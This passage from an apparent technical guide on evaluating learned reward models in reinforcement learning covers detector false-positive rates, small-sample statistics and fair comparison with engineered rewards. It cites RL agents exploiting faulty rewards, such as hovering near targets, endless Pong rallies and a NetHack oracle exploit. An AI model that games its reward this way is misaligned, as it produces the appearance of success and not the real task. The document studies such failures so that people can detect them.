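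Unlike the highest-scoring episodes, a random sample of episodes can show how often the policy succeeds overall and how many real successes the reward misses. If the reward keeps rising but the judged success rate doesn't, the user should stop training and find out why.

A reward can pass all of these checks and still fail later, when the policy reaches scenes that were not in any of the recordings. The endless Pong rallies, for example, came from a reward model trained only on early play. A fault can also stay hidden until the agent becomes more skilled. In NetHack, only agents that could survive for a long time exploited the faulty oracle test.

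### How a good detector gives bad rewards

Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a success detector rewards 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector rewards 45 of the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures, so slightly more than half of the rewards go to failed attempts.

In general, if $p$ is the policy's success rate, $c$ the share of successes that the detector catches and $f$ the share of failures that it passes, then

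$$\text{share of false rewards}=\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f+p\,c}$$

The table compares this detector with a stricter one, which catches only 60% of successes but passes only 0.5% of failures.

| Policy's success rate | False rewards, lenient detector | False rewards, strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 45% |
| 5% | 51% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

Both detectors are least reliable at the start of training, when failures are most common. A test on equal numbers of successes and failures, as in the bottom row, therefore overstates how reliable either detector will be at first.

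Huang and colleagues set their threshold using only genuine successes, at the score that about 90% of those successes reached. This controls how many successes the detector accepts but not how many failures. In Minigrid, a simple grid world, their two CLIP-based models accepted at least 96% of the test clips that matched the instruction, but 27% to 30% of the clips they accepted did not match. Setting a threshold therefore requires recorded failures as well as successes, and an estimate of how often the current policy succeeds.

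### Why false successes do more harm than missed ones

If a detector misses 30% of real successes, a policy that always completes the task still earns an average reward of 0.7 per episode, compared with zero for an ordinary failure, so training still favours completing the task. But if the detector also always accepts a gripper hovering over a drawer handle, hovering earns 1 per episode and is easier to learn. Hovering may have been rare when the detector's error rate was measured, but training can make it the policy's usual behaviour, so that error rate may no longer hold.

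Huang and colleagues tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge* by replacing the VLM with programs that read the agent's exact position. The agent had to get through three rooms by following a list of instructions. It earned a reward for each instruction it completed and a separate reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score in the table is the area under the reward curve, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

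| Reward for following instructions | Success rate | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Instructions rewarded in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent with no reward for following instructions, which is equivalent to one whose detector misses every success, still did much better than the agents with false rewards. When the reward only required being near a target, an agent could earn it while falling off a cliff beside the target. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept following the last one, to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key that opens it. Carrying out every instruction would have earned the highest total reward, but the agent rarely did so.

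The novelty reward makes missed successes look less harmful than they are. With neither the novelty reward nor the instruction reward, the agent never reached the exit, but adding only the correct instruction reward raised its success rate to 100%. A detector that misses nearly every success can therefore stop an agent from learning if nothing else encourages it to explore. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge choosing long tasks with very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false rewards.

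Another test compared removing the reward from a share of the true targets with adding a false reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same share of the map. The false rewards did more damage, although each was small and could be collected only once.

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents that received trained VLM rewards also scored 22% to 50% lower than agents trained with the same algorithm and no VLM reward. Before agent training, about 98% of the recorded Crafter clips that the reward models accepted did match the instruction, so high precision on recordings did not guarantee good training. False rewards may not explain all of the drop in Crafter, though, because the instructions were a fixed list that didn't cover events such as a zombie attack, and following them correctly could also lower an agent's score.

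Huang and colleagues' remedy pays each instruction only once, and pays less for an instruction that the detector reports too often:

$$r=\begin{cases}1-q & \text{if the score reaches the threshold}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the share of recent steps on which the detector reported that the instruction had been fulfilled. If it reported this for "climb the ladder" on 30% of steps, the reward would be 0.7. In Minigrid, this reward raised the scores of the two kinds of agent from 12.4 and 19.4 to 37.5 and 33.6, though an agent rewarded only for novelty scored 55.5. In Crafter it lowered the scores, because the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking, to stay alive.

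### Help that the headline leaves out

Even when independent judges confirm that a policy has improved, the reward may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that exploration, policy design, how the scene is reset and the environment all affect the result. The table lists the kinds of help that are easiest to miss in a claim that an agent learned from one sentence or a few pictures.

| Help | What it contributes | How to check its effect |
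|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Exact positions for the reward, the policy or both | Repeat the test with positions estimated from cameras |
| A success measure used for selection | A way to pick the best reward or policy, as in Eureka | Select with one measure and test with another |
| Informative episode endings | A signal that an event such as a fall is bad | Give every episode the same length |
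| Demonstrations | A route to the first successes | Train an imitation policy on the same recordings |
| A base policy | Some ability to do the task already | Report its success rate before training |
| Manual resets | Objects back within reach after every attempt | Count the resets and the time they take |

Episode endings are a less obvious source of information about the task. Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings in their robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent, although the game still restarted. A simple test is to give an agent a constant reward of 1 per step. If a robot then learns to stay on its feet, it has learned this from the endings, since a fall ends the episode and cuts off its reward.

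All of this help is legitimate, and a factory may be willing to supply 20 demonstrations and a person to reset the parts. But the agent with the engineered reward must have access to the same help. Otherwise, the comparison reflects the effect of the help as well as the reward.

### Faults in hand-written rewards

A poor engineered reward can also make a comparison misleading. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how experts design rewards by trial and error.

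Booth and colleagues first showed in computer experiments that this process can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings. Such a reward can work well during design but badly with another algorithm. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found evidence of the same overfitting.

The experts also made a more basic mistake, typically scoring each action by how good they judged it to be in that situation, even though an agent maximises its total score over time. Suppose an agent must eat and drink, with food and water in different corners. A designer gives it 1 point for each step on which it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. These scores rank single moments sensibly, but an agent that stays beside the water, always hungry, collects 50 points in 100 steps. One that walks back and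 forth, satisfied for 40 steps and thirsty for 60, collects only 40, so training favours the agent that never eats.

A designer can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the reward with a person's choices between whole attempts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the preferences implied by a reward function match an expert's. Its user study used a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, an environment where Booth and colleagues had found that practitioners struggle. Participants chose between reward functions on behalf of an expert. In one condition they saw only the functions, and in another they also saw the coefficient.

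In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned rewards by hand for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and ten chose a dense reward. One of the researchers reviewed the 148 pairs of clips used to collect the expert's preferences. When both clips showed a safe landing, the expert tended to prefer the faster one. A test of success alone would have scored these pairs as ties, so comparisons can also reveal preferences that the designer left out.

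### Equal effort and a neutral score

A benchmark's engineered reward may have been tuned for an older algorithm. If researchers compare it with their own reward using a newer algorithm, and adjust that algorithm's settings only for their own reward, the engineered reward is at a disadvantage. For a fairer test, researchers can tune the settings separately for each reward, with the same number of training runs for each, and then repeat the comparison with a second algorithm.

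The number of attempts matters because the best of many will look good partly by luck. Suppose 16 reward programs are equally good, and the measured success rates of their policies vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 16 will score about 18 points above the average. Retraining from scratch with the best program and reporting only the new runs removes this bias. For a fair comparison, the engineer also needs 16 attempts.

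Few projects record how much time people spent writing a reward and how much they spent comparing examples. The paper on the backflip gave no hand-written reward for it, but OpenAI's announcement did. The researchers spent two hours writing this reward, a short formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum that includes the robot's height. The comparisons used to train the other robot took less than an hour. Both robots learned to flip, and OpenAI considers the one trained on comparisons much more elegant. The times are useful evidence about human effort, but the judgement of quality comes from the method's developers.

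Using the engineered reward as the final score can also favour the agent trained to maximise it. An agent trained on a learned reward has done well if it scores as high, but a slightly lower score is harder to interpret, because the engineered reward may include something the user never wanted. The simulated walker, for example, reached the maximum score on one leg, which is not what people wanted.

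Researchers can avoid this problem by using a success test that neither side of the comparison used for training or selection. For tasks without a clear success test, people can compare recordings without knowing which agent made them. An agent trained on a person's yes-or-no answers is also worth including, since this is often the cheapest alternative on a real robot.

### What 20 trials can show

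Robot trials take time, so many results rest on 10 or 20 attempts. In Lee and colleagues' toy monkey task, the policy trained on RoboReward's scores succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and the policy trained on a person's answers succeeded in 15. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit such a result. With $\hat p$ for the observed success rate, $n$ for the number of trials and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

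$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70% for its true success rate, and one that succeeds in 15 of 20 has an interval of about 53% to 89%. Both policies could have a true success rate of 60%.

The policies could differ in quality even though their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives $p=0.19$. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 5 points in favour of RoboReward to 49 points in favour of the person. The human judge may therefore be much better than the reward model or slightly worse, and 20 trials are too few to tell.

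The same results do show that training with RoboReward helped. The base policy succeeded once in 20 trials, which gives an interval of about 1% to 24%, well below RoboReward's 30% to 70%. Twenty trials are enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank two fairly good policies. If the true rates were 50% and 75%, researchers would need nearly 60 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

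Researchers also need to repeat the training with each reward and report every run, because another run with the same reward could produce a better or worse policy. More trials of the same two policies wouldn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The intervals apply only to the towel, camera position and toy used in the trials. Even under those conditions, they assume that both policies faced equally difficult starting positions and that the researchers fixed the number of trials in advance. Alternating between the policies during testing helps, because a loosening gripper or a change in the light then affects both.
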